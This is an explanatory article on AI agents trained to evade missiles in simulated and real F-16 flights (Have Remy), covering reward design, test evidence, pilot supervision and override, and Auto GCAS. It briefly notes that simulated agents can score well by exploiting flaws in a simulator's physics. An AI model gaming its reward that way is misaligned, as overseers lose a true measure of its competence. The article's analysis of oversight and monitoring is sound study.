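Under these conditions, a fast missile approaching head-on from 5 kilometres could arrive in 2.7 seconds, while a slow one chasing a fast aircraft from 15 kilometres would need about 45 seconds and would run out of time before reaching it. The agent may therefore have escaped some missiles by outlasting them rather than dodging them, and the published success rates count both kinds of escape together.

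The agent receives 12 numbers: the aircraft's velocity in three dimensions, its roll, pitch and heading, and the missile's position and velocity relative to the aircraft, also in three dimensions. It controls the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. It is actually three separately trained policies (a policy is a mapping from observations to actions), and a short written rule selects one according to the missile's position:

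| Missile's position | What the policy does | What earns reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond 8 km and more than 30° off the tail | Turns away | A steep bank, a level nose and speed, then nearly level wings from 8.5 km |
| Beyond 8 km and within 30° of the tail | Flies directly away | The missile straight behind, level wings and nose, and speed |
| Within 8 km | Turns hard to dodge | A bank of about 85°, a level nose and fast rotation of the line of sight |

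The last reward in the table directly exploits the missile's guidance. The missile's commanded acceleration is proportional to the rotation rate of the line of sight, so an aircraft that makes the line rotate faster forces the missile to turn harder, eventually to its limit.

Niu and colleagues trained all three policies with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It uses one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward will follow. After a batch of simulated flights, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than estimated and lowers the probability of the others. It limits the size of each change so that one unusual batch cannot ruin the policy. The short-range policy first learned to hold a steep turn, and only then received a reward for rotating the line of sight. Training the policies took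 about 27,000 simulated flights in total on a personal computer, far fewer than the billions of simulated missions that Lockheed Martin describes.

None of the three rewards is for surviving. A hit ends the training flight, so the agent loses any later reward, but the algorithm discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, and the simulator runs 200 steps a second. A reward one second away therefore counts for only about 13 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward two seconds away for less than 2 per cent. The agent learns to bank, keep its nose level and rotate the line of sight, and its designers rely on these behaviours to keep it from being hit.

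The researchers chose the 8-kilometre threshold after testing the short-range policy from different distances. It did best when it started at 8 to 9 kilometres. It did worse from further out, which is odd because an aircraft with more room could simply fly straight and wait. They found that an aircraft that began its hard turn at 12 kilometres was already banked at about 85 degrees when the missile was 8 kilometres away. Starting with level wings at that distance gave a considerably higher success rate. Here, too, turning hard too early reduced the aircraft's chances, but partly because the aircraft was already banked, and not only because the missile could correct its course.

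### What the 81 per cent means

The three-stage agent escaped in 80.89 per cent of the final tests. The researchers compared it with their adaptation of an earlier learning method, and with a policy that simply held a steep turn:

| Strategy | Escapes | Hardest turn forced on the missile, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage agent | 80.89% | 44.9 g |
| Earlier learning method | 34.14% | 27.5 g |
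| Steep turn | 3.34% | 16.3 g |

The last column supports the researchers' explanation. The missiles' limits ranged from 40 to 50 g, so the agent, unlike the other strategies, regularly pushed them to their maximum.

The steep turn is a poor substitute for a human pilot. Pilots do use that manoeuvre, but they can choose when to begin and reverse it, while the simulated version just kept turning. No pilot flew the same engagements, so the 3.34 per cent is weak evidence of whether the agent would beat a trained person. The comparison with the earlier learning method is fairer because both methods used the same observations and controls. However, the earlier method's reward included a penalty that the researchers credit with keeping the aircraft below 6 g in a sample flight. The three-stage agent had no such penalty, so some of its advantage may come from being freer to turn hard.

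The agent still lost roughly one engagement in five. It escaped 85.06 per cent of missiles detected beyond 8 kilometres, which implies about 71 per cent for those detected closer, if the tests were spread evenly over distance. Its success rate also fell to 75.63 per cent against missiles using augmented proportional navigation, which adds a correction for the target's own acceleration. The agent had not trained against this rule, so the modest drop is encouraging. But the rule closely resembles the one used in training, and an enemy could choose a less familiar one. Niu and colleagues also cite a recent study that trained an agent against a changing population of opponents to prepare it for unknown types of missile.

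The test conditions imply about 72,000 simulated engagements per strategy, enough to keep random error in the success rate to a fraction of a percentage point. The real success rate could differ from the simulated one by far more if the simulation makes a wrong assumption about the missile.

The most generous assumption is that the aircraft knows the missile's position and velocity. Palumbo points out that a missile with a passive seeker, such as one that homes on heat, emits nothing that would reveal it is tracking the target. In that case, the aircraft must detect the missile itself and estimate its distance. Mudrik and Oshman gave their simulated sensors an angular error of 5 milliradians, which is about 40 metres at 8 kilometres. Niu and colleagues report no tests with errors like these or with false data supplied by an enemy.

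They also tested only one missile at a time. If the agent had the same chance of surviving each missile, it would survive two in succession about 65 per cent of the time and three about 53 per cent. Missiles arriving together from different directions could be worse, because turning away from one may mean turning towards another, and the agent receives the position of only one. Other researchers have proposed a tool that helps pilots judge the threat from several missiles at long range. This keeps a human in the loop, but it needs more time than a missile 5 kilometres away allows.

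Some of the simplifications favour the missile. It never slows down, because the researchers wanted to represent a modern missile whose motor can fire twice. They also describe no lag in its response, although lag is one of a target's best chances of escape. The aircraft has no flares or jamming. For these reasons, 81 per cent should not be treated as an upper limit on what such an agent could achieve, but the study does not show whether its simplifications raise or lower that figure overall.

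The flight model includes the F-16's aerodynamics and engine, which makes it more realistic than the moving points used in the older calculations. However, the agent moves the control surfaces directly, bypassing the flight computer that would restrict its manoeuvres in a real F-16. Only flight tests can show whether an agent trained in simulation can fly a real aircraft at all.

The simulation also has no terrain, only a minimum altitude of 1,000 metres. The agent keeps the aircraft's nose level because that earns reward, but the 12 numbers it receives do not include height, so it would respond in the same way at 300 metres as at 9,000.

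### What the reward leaves out

Niu and colleagues train the agent to maximise a reward that does not include limiting the strain on a pilot. To hold its height in a steady turn at 85 degrees of bank, an aircraft must pull about 1 ÷ cos 85°, or 11.5 g. An F-16 is normally limited to 9 g. At that bank angle, the simulated aircraft must therefore exceed the limit or lose height, and the reward does not directly penalise either. It also does not account for how suddenly the load comes on or how long it lasts, both of which affect whether a pilot stays conscious.

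Neither the reward nor the observations include other aircraft. A fighter often flies beside a wingman, who may be dodging the same missile. An agent with no information about the wingman can turn into the wingman's path, and a simulation without a wingman will still count the escape as a success.

The simulation also leaves out the aircraft's mission. An aircraft that flies directly away for 25 seconds travels 7 to 12 kilometres, and the reward encourages it to speed up. That may be right for a lone fighter, but a fighter protecting a bomber would leave the bomber behind, and a tanker returning with little fuel might survive the missile and then be unable to reach the carrier.

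Some of these concerns would be technically easy to add to the training, which already heavily penalises the agent for exceeding set limits on bank, pitch and speed when it is turning away or fleeing. The researchers counted no breaches when they tested those two policies, and they could penalise high g in the same way. Choosing the limit would be harder, since a gentler turn may let more missiles hit. The study does not measure how much each extra g improves the chance of survival, so a commander could not use it to decide how much risk to the pilot to accept.

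A pilot's override would not necessarily solve the problem. If the pilot interrupted the agent halfway through a turn and then handed control back, the aircraft could be steeply banked when the missile reached 8 kilometres, and the short-range policy did markedly worse from that position. A turn violent enough to make the pilot black out would also incapacitate the only person aboard who could stop it.

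## An AI flies an F-16 against simulated missiles: Have Remy, 2025

Niu and colleagues' agent flew only in simulation. In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's development division, to train agents for much the same task, then had them fly a real aircraft. They named the project Have Remy after the rat in the film *Ratatouille* who controls a cook's movements, according to Defense One.

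The fullest account comes from three participants who spoke to Aerospace America: First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer who had taught AI at the school; Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot; and Matthew Beard, a manager at Lockheed Martin. They describe Have Remy mainly as a test of method, to find out whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations would still fly as intended in a real jet. Missile evasion gave the team a demanding task for that test.

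### Training in thousands of slightly wrong simulators

Every simulator differs slightly from the aircraft it imitates. Suppose a simulated jet begins to turn 0.3 seconds after a command and the real one takes 0.5. An agent that has learned to turn at the last useful moment will turn the real jet 0.2 seconds late every time, and a missile closing at 900 metres per second covers 180 metres in that time. More practice in the same simulator will not correct the agent's timing, because that timing works there.

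Domain randomisation deals with this by changing the simulator from one training flight to the next. Designers pick a range for each quantity they are unsure of, such as 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for the delay, and draw a new value at random for each flight. They then train the agent to maximise its average reward over all these versions:

J(π) = average over ξ of R(π, ξ)

Here π is the agent's policy, ξ is the list of settings drawn for one flight, and R is the total reward the policy earns under those settings. A policy that depends on a delay of exactly 0.3 seconds scores badly under most settings. Training therefore favours manoeuvres that work across the whole range, or policies that adjust during the flight if the agent's inputs show how the aircraft has just responded. Wang hoped the real aircraft would be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations" from training.

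If the range is too narrow, the real aircraft may lie outside it. If it is too wide, the agent learns a cautious compromise that performs worse because it also covers conditions that never occur. Average performance can also hide a weakness, because slightly better results in common conditions may outweigh complete failure in a rare one.

The range is much harder to choose when there is an attacker. Engineers can measure an F-16's delay and narrow the range around it, but they can't do this for an enemy missile because its owner keeps its lag, turning limit and steering rule secret and may change them after the agent's training ends.

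Lockheed Martin produced dozens of agents for the first phase. According to Wu, the best performers moved from low-fidelity to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulations. Low-fidelity simulators run fast, which is how Lockheed Martin could run billions of simulated missions, but an agent can score well in one by exploiting a flaw in its physics. Retesting the agent in a simulator without that flaw will reveal the problem. Retesting also corrects for luck, since the top score among dozens of agents is probably due in part to chance. However, it would not catch an error shared by all the simulators, and the most likely shared error is a wrong assumption about the missile.

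In the last stage, the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five agents then flew the aircraft, on about half a dozen flights over Edwards in autumn 2025.

### Pressing "go"

The X-62A has two seats and extra computers that can take over its controls. Calspan, a flight-research company that worked on the aircraft, says the test software runs alongside the original flight control computer, and that both the aircraft and a safety pilot monitor the software to prevent damage. Niu and colleagues' simulated F-16 had no such protection.

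For each trial, students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the jet. The crew of two took off manually, then chose a scenario and an agent and pressed "go" on the tablet to give the agent control. The flight and the strain on the crew were real, but the missile was simulated in a "live, virtual, constructive" environment, in which a real aircraft faces computer-generated opponents.

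Control returned to the crew when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. The crew then landed or set up another run. According to The Aviationist, the X-62A's test pilots can also disengage the AI earlier if necessary. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or planned trials under set conditions, which is roughly 17 a flight.

All three endings are sensible in a test, but the third would be dangerous in combat. When an agent breaks a safety limit over Edwards, the crew get back a jet in an awkward attitude, but nothing is chasing it and they can take several seconds to work out its orientation. In a real attack, they would get it back at its least stable moment, with perhaps two seconds before the missile arrived. The research on drivers suggests that they could grab the controls in that time but not understand the situation.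 A fielded system would need to respond differently to a breached limit, for example by easing the turn while keeping control.

The crew rode as passengers, and Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating". Pilots can tense their legs and abdomen before a violent turn to keep blood in the brain. They get less warning of the turn when they are only watching, so they may be less fit to supervise it than to fly it.

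### Banking right to go left

Most of the agents' manoeuvres looked familiar. Wu describes the aircraft rolling 180 degrees and pulling steeply downwards, or weaving from side to side. But sometimes the agents did things he did not recognise as missile evasion.

In one manoeuvre Wang recalls, the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the stick forward, whereas a pilot would normally bank left and pull back. Wang and the pilot floated up out of their seats as the jet swung through a wide outside turn, then nosed over into a dive.

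The manoeuvre is odd but makes geometrical sense. Pulling back on the stick makes the wings force the aircraft towards its roof. Pushing the stick far enough forward reverses the force, so it acts towards the belly and the crew feel negative g. When an aircraft banks right, its belly faces left, so pushing that far moves it left and down.

A rough calculation shows why that might be useful. If the aircraft banks 60 degrees to the right and pushes to minus 2 g, the wings accelerate it at 2 × sin 60°, or 1.7 g, to the left and 2 × cos 60°, or 1 g, downwards, with gravity adding another 1 g down. A pilot could get the same acceleration by rolling 120 degrees to the left and pulling 2 g, but that takes twice as much roll. At a roll rate of 180 degrees per second, the push saves a third of a second, during which a missile closing at 900 metres per second covers 300 metres. These numbers are illustrative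 and do not come from the flight.

Pilots have good reasons not to do this. An F-16 can pull about three times as hard as it can push, so the manoeuvre works only for fairly gentle turns. People also tolerate negative g badly, and a spell of it lowers their resistance to the positive g that follows, which flight surgeons call the push-pull effect. This matters because a dive that begins with a push usually ends with a hard pull. The agent may have found a faster way down and to the left, or its training may have given it no reason to avoid negative g. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the participants have said how negative g affected the agent's reward.

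Engineers could settle much of this afterwards by putting the aircraft back in the same starting position in the simulator, flying the push and the conventional turn thousands of times each against missiles with varied characteristics, and comparing the results. The push would be a discovery if it did clearly better and kept within the limits of the jet and crew, but if it did better against only one exact missile model, the agent would have learned a quirk of the simulator. Lockheed Martin says its engineers did recreate behaviour from the flights in simulation, and that they could develop, debug and test an update in hours.

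The crew in the cockpit have no such opportunity. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) argues that the Air Force has no guidance to teach operators how to tell whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". Search, an Air Force test pilot who supervised the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany fighters, describes having to stop an agent that was supposed to hold a height and speed inside an area on a map. When it turned inappropriately, he commanded a heading the team had planned in advance, because another unexpected turn might have led to a mid-air collision.

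That was an easier judgement than Wang and his pilot would have faced under fire. The task had a visible right answer, an expert was on call, and stopping the agent cost very little. The last of these matters a great deal, as a simple rule for intervening shows. Let p be the chance that a surprising manoeuvre is a mistake. Taking over is worthwhile when:

p × harm from letting a bad manoeuvre continue > (1 − p) × harm from spoiling a good one

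In a test with an imaginary missile, interrupting a good manoeuvre wastes a trial, while allowing a bad one to continue could destroy the jet, so the crew should stop at the slightest doubt. In combat, interrupting a good escape could kill them. If that is as harmful as allowing a bad one to continue, they should take over only when they think a mistake is more likely than not. If it is four times as harmful, they should be at least 80 per cent sure of a mistake, which is hard when they are floating out of their seats. Search says a test pilot's instinct is to stop when a machine does something unexpected. That instinct is right for flight testing, but crews who followed it in combat would probably interrupt too often.

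Search wants simulators to map how reliable an agent is at each kind of task, and operators to compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training. Both steps could help here because they happen before take-off, and nobody can consult a reliability map during a 5-second engagement.

Another aid is a display of the agent's intentions. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* argues that pilots benefit from seeing the system's knowledge, reasons, next action and certainty, but that showing everything can add to their workload. A line on the visor showing the next two seconds of flight might be about as much as a pilot could absorb. It would at least have warned Wang of the push. In the stall experiment, airline pilots responded about twice as fast when they expected the emergency.

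The Have Remy students also commented on new monitoring algorithms, which measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. These should catch an agent whose performance breaks down in real flight, but will not catch one that repeats a bad habit it learned in the simulator. If the agent had made the same push in simulation, the monitor would have reported a perfect match.

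In April 2026, the Test Pilot School used the X-62A to test stronger safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within boundaries set by its users, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. With a minimum height and a maximum g, for example, the crew would need to judge only whether those limits were right, without working out what the agent was trying to do or whether a strange manoeuvre was clever. But a rule strict enough to forbid every dangerous manoeuvre will also forbid some that would have saved the aircraft.

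### What 100 test points can support

OJ Sanchez, who ran Skunk Works at the time, told reporters that the pilot "didn't have to do anything" after the warning, and that the jet's response was tactically sound. He described the demonstration accurately, but it is easy to read too much into his account. Some websites have even wrongly reported a real missile attack.

The missile and the warning were both simulated, so the flights did not test the first two steps of an evasion, in which a sensor picks out the missile against the ground and someone decides whether the alarm is genuine. The participants say the agent responded to a missile that the simulation supplied, although Defense One writes that the onboard AI "detected" it. As far as the participants describe, the agents also practised only part of a normal defence. The Aviationist points out that real missile evasion also involves jamming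 and releasing flares and chaff (strips that reflect radar), which an agent would have to coordinate with its turns.

Nobody has published an escape rate. Wang, Wu and Beard all say that the project did not focus on whether the agents avoided every missile, and that some scenarios made escape impossible. All three also say that the method successfully transferred the agents' skills from simulation to flight, and Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust". But an agent that escapes 30 per cent of missiles both in the simulator and in the air has transferred perfectly, and it would still be a bad thing to rely on.

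The flights used a real aircraft, the X-62A, but the missiles were still simulated. They therefore tested whether the training had covered the aircraft's true behaviour, but not whether it had covered a real missile's. A combat system needs training that covers both, and the missile is the more worrying gap because an enemy controls how it behaves.

Even if 100 independent trials had all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05). At least five agents shared these trials, or about 20 each, and an agent that succeeded in all 20 could still have a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent. The trials were also not fully independent, since each flight used the same aircraft and crew for a series of runs.

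Frequent updates weaken the evidence further. Lockheed Martin presents it as a strength that engineers could correct an agent and send the new version to the aircraft within hours. However, the corrected agent is slightly different, so its predecessor's flights are only indirect evidence about it. Search warns that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still make an error because of a bug in the latest update. The Aviationist could not tell from Lockheed Martin's announcement whether the team had flown and retrained the agent repeatedly or had gone through the stages once, so it is also unclear how many of the 100 points came from any one version.

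Lockheed Martin concludes that people can safely monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. Crews repeatedly handed the jet over to the AI and took it back during the flights, which is decent evidence that people can control it, at least when no real missile is coming. The evidence that they can understand it is much weaker, because a fighter pilot on the project saw manoeuvres he did not recognise.

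Despite these problems, the Have Remy agents, trained in hours on simplified physics, flew a real fighter near its limits, mostly in ways that pilots recognised. Before 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that they would. The agents have still not been compared with human pilots flying the same engagements, and a commander choosing between agents and pilots would want that comparison.

### Supervising an AI pilot while doing another job

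Supporters of AI pilots want to free the human pilot for other work, such as warning a wingman or looking for the launcher while an agent dodges the missile. But a pilot busy with that work is a poor safeguard against the agent's mistakes, so researchers at the University of Iowa have studied how pilots divide their attention.

In the first experiment in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) put nine evaluation pilots through nine scenarios in live flight. Each pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. To measure trust as it changed, without interrupting the pilots to ask about it, the researchers tracked whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how often the pilot looked back to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. They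 compared these measures with conventional questionnaires.

The signs are sensible, but each has other explanations. A pilot may stop checking the agent because they trust it or because the other task has become too demanding. Highland and colleagues also acknowledged that they still had to determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low.

Smith and Schnell (2026) tried to improve how pilots divide their attention in a later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. Pilots went through live combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomous control while working on non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without a new attention calibration system. Smith and Schnell recorded eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, the pilots performed their tasks better overall, trusted the autonomy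 more and had a lower mental workload.

The improvements in performance and workload are encouraging for anyone who wants pilots to do two jobs at once. The increase in trust is harder to interpret. Trust is calibrated when pilots rely on a machine as much as its reliability warrants, so more trust is an improvement only if they began with too little. Because the autonomy was simulated, it is also unclear how the same pilots would respond to a real agent with its own unexpected faults. For evasion, the most important measure would be how often and how quickly a pilot catches a bad manoeuvre, and a pilot could get worse at this while improving on all three reported measures.

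Trusting an agent the right amount on average may not be enough. Suppose an agent gets 5 of 100 escapes wrong. A pilot who takes over in those 5 cases prevents 5 accidents, while a pilot who takes over in 5 of the other cases prevents none and may cause some, even though both intervene as often as the agent fails. To calibrate their trust well, pilots therefore need to know when an agent is weak, such as against a second missile or at low altitude. They can learn that only from results sorted by condition, which nobody has published for Have Remy.

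Sanchez told Defense One that people will have to become comfortable working alongside AI, and that this takes trust, "just like a human-to-human relationship". He hopes that projects such as Have Remy will reduce people's hesitations. Taking part in the development probably did make the students more comfortable, and they had more reason to be than most people because they had watched the agents fail and improve. But comfort is a risky goal in itself. A pilot can become comfortable with an unreliable agent after a run of easy flights, and an enemy would try to create harder conditions.

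### Which other flights have tested evasion

Before Have Remy, which dealt only with evasion, AI agents had flown the X-62A in broader combat tests. The aircraft made 12 flights in 16 days in December 2022, when some agents fought a simulated opponent at long range and others dogfought one close up, The Aviationist reports. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also helped pay for Smith and Schnell's experiment, later flew the aircraft in mock fights against F-16s with human pilots. The Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode along for one of them in 2024.

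Flights of other aircraft and other tasks have followed quickly:

| Flights | What the agent did | Who could take over | Was missile evasion tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen E with the Centaur agent, May–June 2025 | Manoeuvred in long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire | A safety pilot aboard | Not reported |
| X-62A, Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Dodged simulated missiles | The crew of two | Yes, with a simulated missile and warning |
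| X-62A, HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Intercepted a live aircraft using an infrared sensor | Test pilots aboard | No |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | Controlled the aircraft in flight | A pilot aboard, with a switch | Not reported |
| Gripen E with Saab's own agents, announced November 2026 | Controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios | Not reported | Not reported |

HAVE HEAT comes closest to filling one of Have Remy's gaps, because its agent had to work from real sensor data. Lockheed Martin reports that an infrared pod tracked a T-38 training jet and fed its measurements to the agent, which steered the X-62A into position for an intercept. People remained aboard, and *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) names the school's director of research and a squadron commander as the two who set off on one mission. A missile would be a much harder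 target for such a sensor because it is smaller than a T-38 and far faster, and the agent would have seconds to find it. The next logical test is to combine the two projects and have an agent evade something that a real sensor has detected.

The VENOM programme matters because it uses ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) describes a kit that automates the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, and lets the pilot change between human and AI control by flipping a switch. DARPA calls this human-on-the-loop testing. That label may be fair in long-range combat, where a pilot could have time to notice a bad decision, but the switch would be much less useful in a 5-second missile escape. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in real warfare.

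The Swedish manufacturer Saab used Centaur, an AI agent from the defence company Helsing, in its first publicised AI-controlled flights. By the third sortie, on 3 June 2025, Centaur was flying against a human-piloted Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Nordic Defence Sector reports that a safety pilot in the AI-controlled aircraft was ready to take over. GovConExec notes that Helsing describes Centaur as capable of evasive manoeuvres, but that is a product description, not a flight-test result.

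Saab has since revealed that it too has been flying its own agents, on the Gripen E, for about two years. Peter Nilsson, its head of advanced programmes, told journalists in October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational use and that only the customer's ability to absorb them was delaying it, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). He thought this might take months or a few years. In Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, Saab says that an agent controlled the jet in long-range combat scenarios. An agent in such a fight would normally need to avoid the opponent's missiles, so Saab may well have trained its agents to evade them, but it has reported no results on evasion.

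The Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from its flight-critical software. This makes an agent quicker to update and should stop a faulty one from corrupting the latter, but the agent could still order a turn in the wrong direction even when the flight software works properly. Saab can also now simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in an hour, compared with 1,200 times on its older computers. This will help an agent learn to evade the missiles its designers have modelled, but will do little to correct errors in those models.

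In Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, Sanchez says "you could see" the logic from Have Remy "being applied in a fully pilotless drone", though he thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone will succeed by going straight to highly autonomous drones without gradual steps like this one. A drone avoids some of the difficulties, because it has no pilot to black out and a negative-g push would affect only the airframe. But it also has nobody aboard to switch the system off. Search gives the hypothetical case of a fighter pilot at full speed who can spare attention for only one command to an accompanying drone every five minutes. A missile 5 kilometres away arrives in less than six seconds, so people would have to make any decision about the drone's escape before it took off.

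## Auto GCAS: an automatic recovery that takes control from the pilot

The evidence on the Have Remy agents comes from about 100 test points. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on operational US F-16s since 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval. It does not respond to attackers, but its use provides more than a decade of evidence on how fighter pilots work with a machine that can override them.

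Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or been looking at something else. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, a study of its developers by Niedober, Ho and colleagues written shortly before the system entered service. The first version relied on a radar altimeter, and versions from the early 1990s used a digital terrain map. The Pentagon took another two decades to field the system. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the services to halve their accidents, and a later analysis found that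 ground collisions were as frequent as before, despite numerous warning systems. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the programme, calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft, as Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery*.

### Waiting until the last safe moment

Throughout the flight, the software repeats the same calculation:

1. Find the aircraft's position over a stored terrain map.
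2. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. Take the height of the terrain around that path from the map, and add a margin for errors.
4. Compare the path with the terrain and its margin.
5. If the path is about to touch the margin, roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g.
6. Return control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

The second step lets Auto GCAS wait, because the system calculates whether a recovery would still work and does nothing as long as it would. A simpler device would react whenever the aircraft's present course led into the ground, which happens in every steep dive, including the many that pilots intend to pull out of.

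How late it can wait depends on how hard the aircraft pulls. At constant speed, the height lost in the pull-up is:

height lost = (v² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the load in the pull (5 for a 5 g recovery) and γ is the dive angle. If an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, a 5 g pull loses about 450 metres. If rolling upright first takes one second, the jet falls another 177 metres, so the recovery has to begin at about 630 metres above flat ground. With a gentle 2 g pull, the recovery would have to begin at about 1,810 metres, so it would interrupt far more dives that would not have ended in a crash.

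To find out how early an automatic recovery could begin without bothering pilots, researchers had test pilots fly towards terrain under various conditions and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance recovery by height above the ground, but time worked better. According to Niedober and colleagues, pilots accepted a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed.

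Pilots who know what is going on still need at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery after a warning. In the example dive, the three limits fall in this order:

| Height above ground | What must happen there |
|---|---|
| 980 m | A warning must sound, if the pilot is to have 2 seconds to react |
| 890 m | An automatic recovery can begin without annoying the pilot |
| 630 m | The recovery must begin, or the jet will hit the ground |

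Any warning early enough to be useful will therefore also be a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system for this purpose can be free of nuisance warnings, and that the recovery has to be automatic. Their argument depends only on the computer avoiding the pilot's reaction time, not on it flying better than a pilot.

The 1.5 seconds must also cover every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted path. In the steep dive, the aircraft loses 265 metres of height in that time, which is a generous margin. In a shallow 5-degree descent at the same speed, it loses only 33 metres, so a map error the height of a ten-storey building could use up the whole margin.

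The pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch, but at most about 1.5 seconds remain when it begins, and the pilots who most need it are unconscious or confused. For them, the system works with the human out of the loop, and their important decision is whether to leave it switched on beforehand.

### Why avoiding nuisances ranks above avoiding the ground

Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which means it must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the jet or pilot, or put either in danger. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

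A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention that the pilot did not need, even though the system worked as designed. For example, the system may respond to a hill that the pilot has already seen and is about to pull up to avoid. This differs from a false alarm, in which the threat does not exist.

Putting the system's whole purpose in third place makes sense because pilots can switch it off. Roughly:

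share of collisions prevented = share prevented when on × share of flying with it on

A system that prevents 90 per cent of collisions and always stays on is better than one that would prevent 98 per cent but annoys pilots into switching it off half the time, because the second prevents only 49 per cent. The real loss would probably be worse, because pilots would be most tempted to switch the system off when flying low, where both nuisance activations and collisions are most likely. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that private pilots often ignore or disable warning systems that bother them.

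Nuisance activations can also be dangerous. A jet that suddenly climbs at 5 g out of a close formation may hit the one above it.

### The trade-off in light aircraft

The FAA has sponsored research into a similar system for small private aircraft, which have far more fatal accidents than airliners. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025), Hook, Urban and colleagues measured how well a NASA version protected a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, and how often it would have intervened unnecessarily.

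A light aircraft is slow enough to turn away from a hill as well as climb over it, so this version considers three escapes: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It acts only when the last remaining escape is about to become impossible, and then flies that one. This rule, which the developers call "last man standing", gives the pilot the longest possible time to act first, but by the time the system acts, the other two escapes are no longer possible.

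To test protection, the researchers simulated more than 60,000 randomly chosen situations, and the system prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of them. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains near stall speed, when the aircraft has little ability to climb or turn. Left turns had a slightly lower success rate than right turns (96.61 per cent against 98.78), apparently because the software predicted their path less accurately.

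To test for unnecessary takeovers, the researchers used recordings of real flights near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. Aircraft broadcast their position and speed about once a second, and the researchers estimated other values, such as the angle of bank, from those broadcasts. They ran the software on 8,241 stretches of flight, and it would have taken control at least once in 34 per cent of them.

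The total was 6,757 activations in 3,377 hours, or two an hour. LeClair and colleagues give the fatal accident rate for this kind of flying as 0.98 per 100,000 hours, and Hook and colleagues cite research suggesting that ground avoidance could prevent up to about a quarter of those accidents. At these rates, the system would take control roughly 800,000 times for each fatal accident it prevented. The ratio across all private flying is probably lower, because many of the recorded flights were by students practising landings beside a busy airport. A few activations were justified, including some during practice emergency landings away from any runway. But no plausible correction would bring the rate down to an acceptable level.

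Most of the problems occurred near runways, where pilots deliberately fly towards the ground. The software already blocks activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the March 2021 recordings, this cut the number of activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and raised the share of flights without any from 40 to 66 per cent. Larger rectangles would prevent more activations, but would also remove protection from aircraft flying slowly and close to the ground. Hook and colleagues point out that an automatic pull-up during take-off or landing could itself endanger the aircraft.

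The trade-off is not fixed, however. Most of the simulated recoveries cleared the terrain by a comfortable margin, which suggests that the system could have waited longer with little added risk. LeClair and colleagues also describe flight tests of another version of the NASA software, which flew 53 times with few nuisances and avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents. Those flights totalled only 61 hours, so they provide little evidence about rare failures, but they were long enough to reveal a system that intervened twice an hour.

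### The record in fighters

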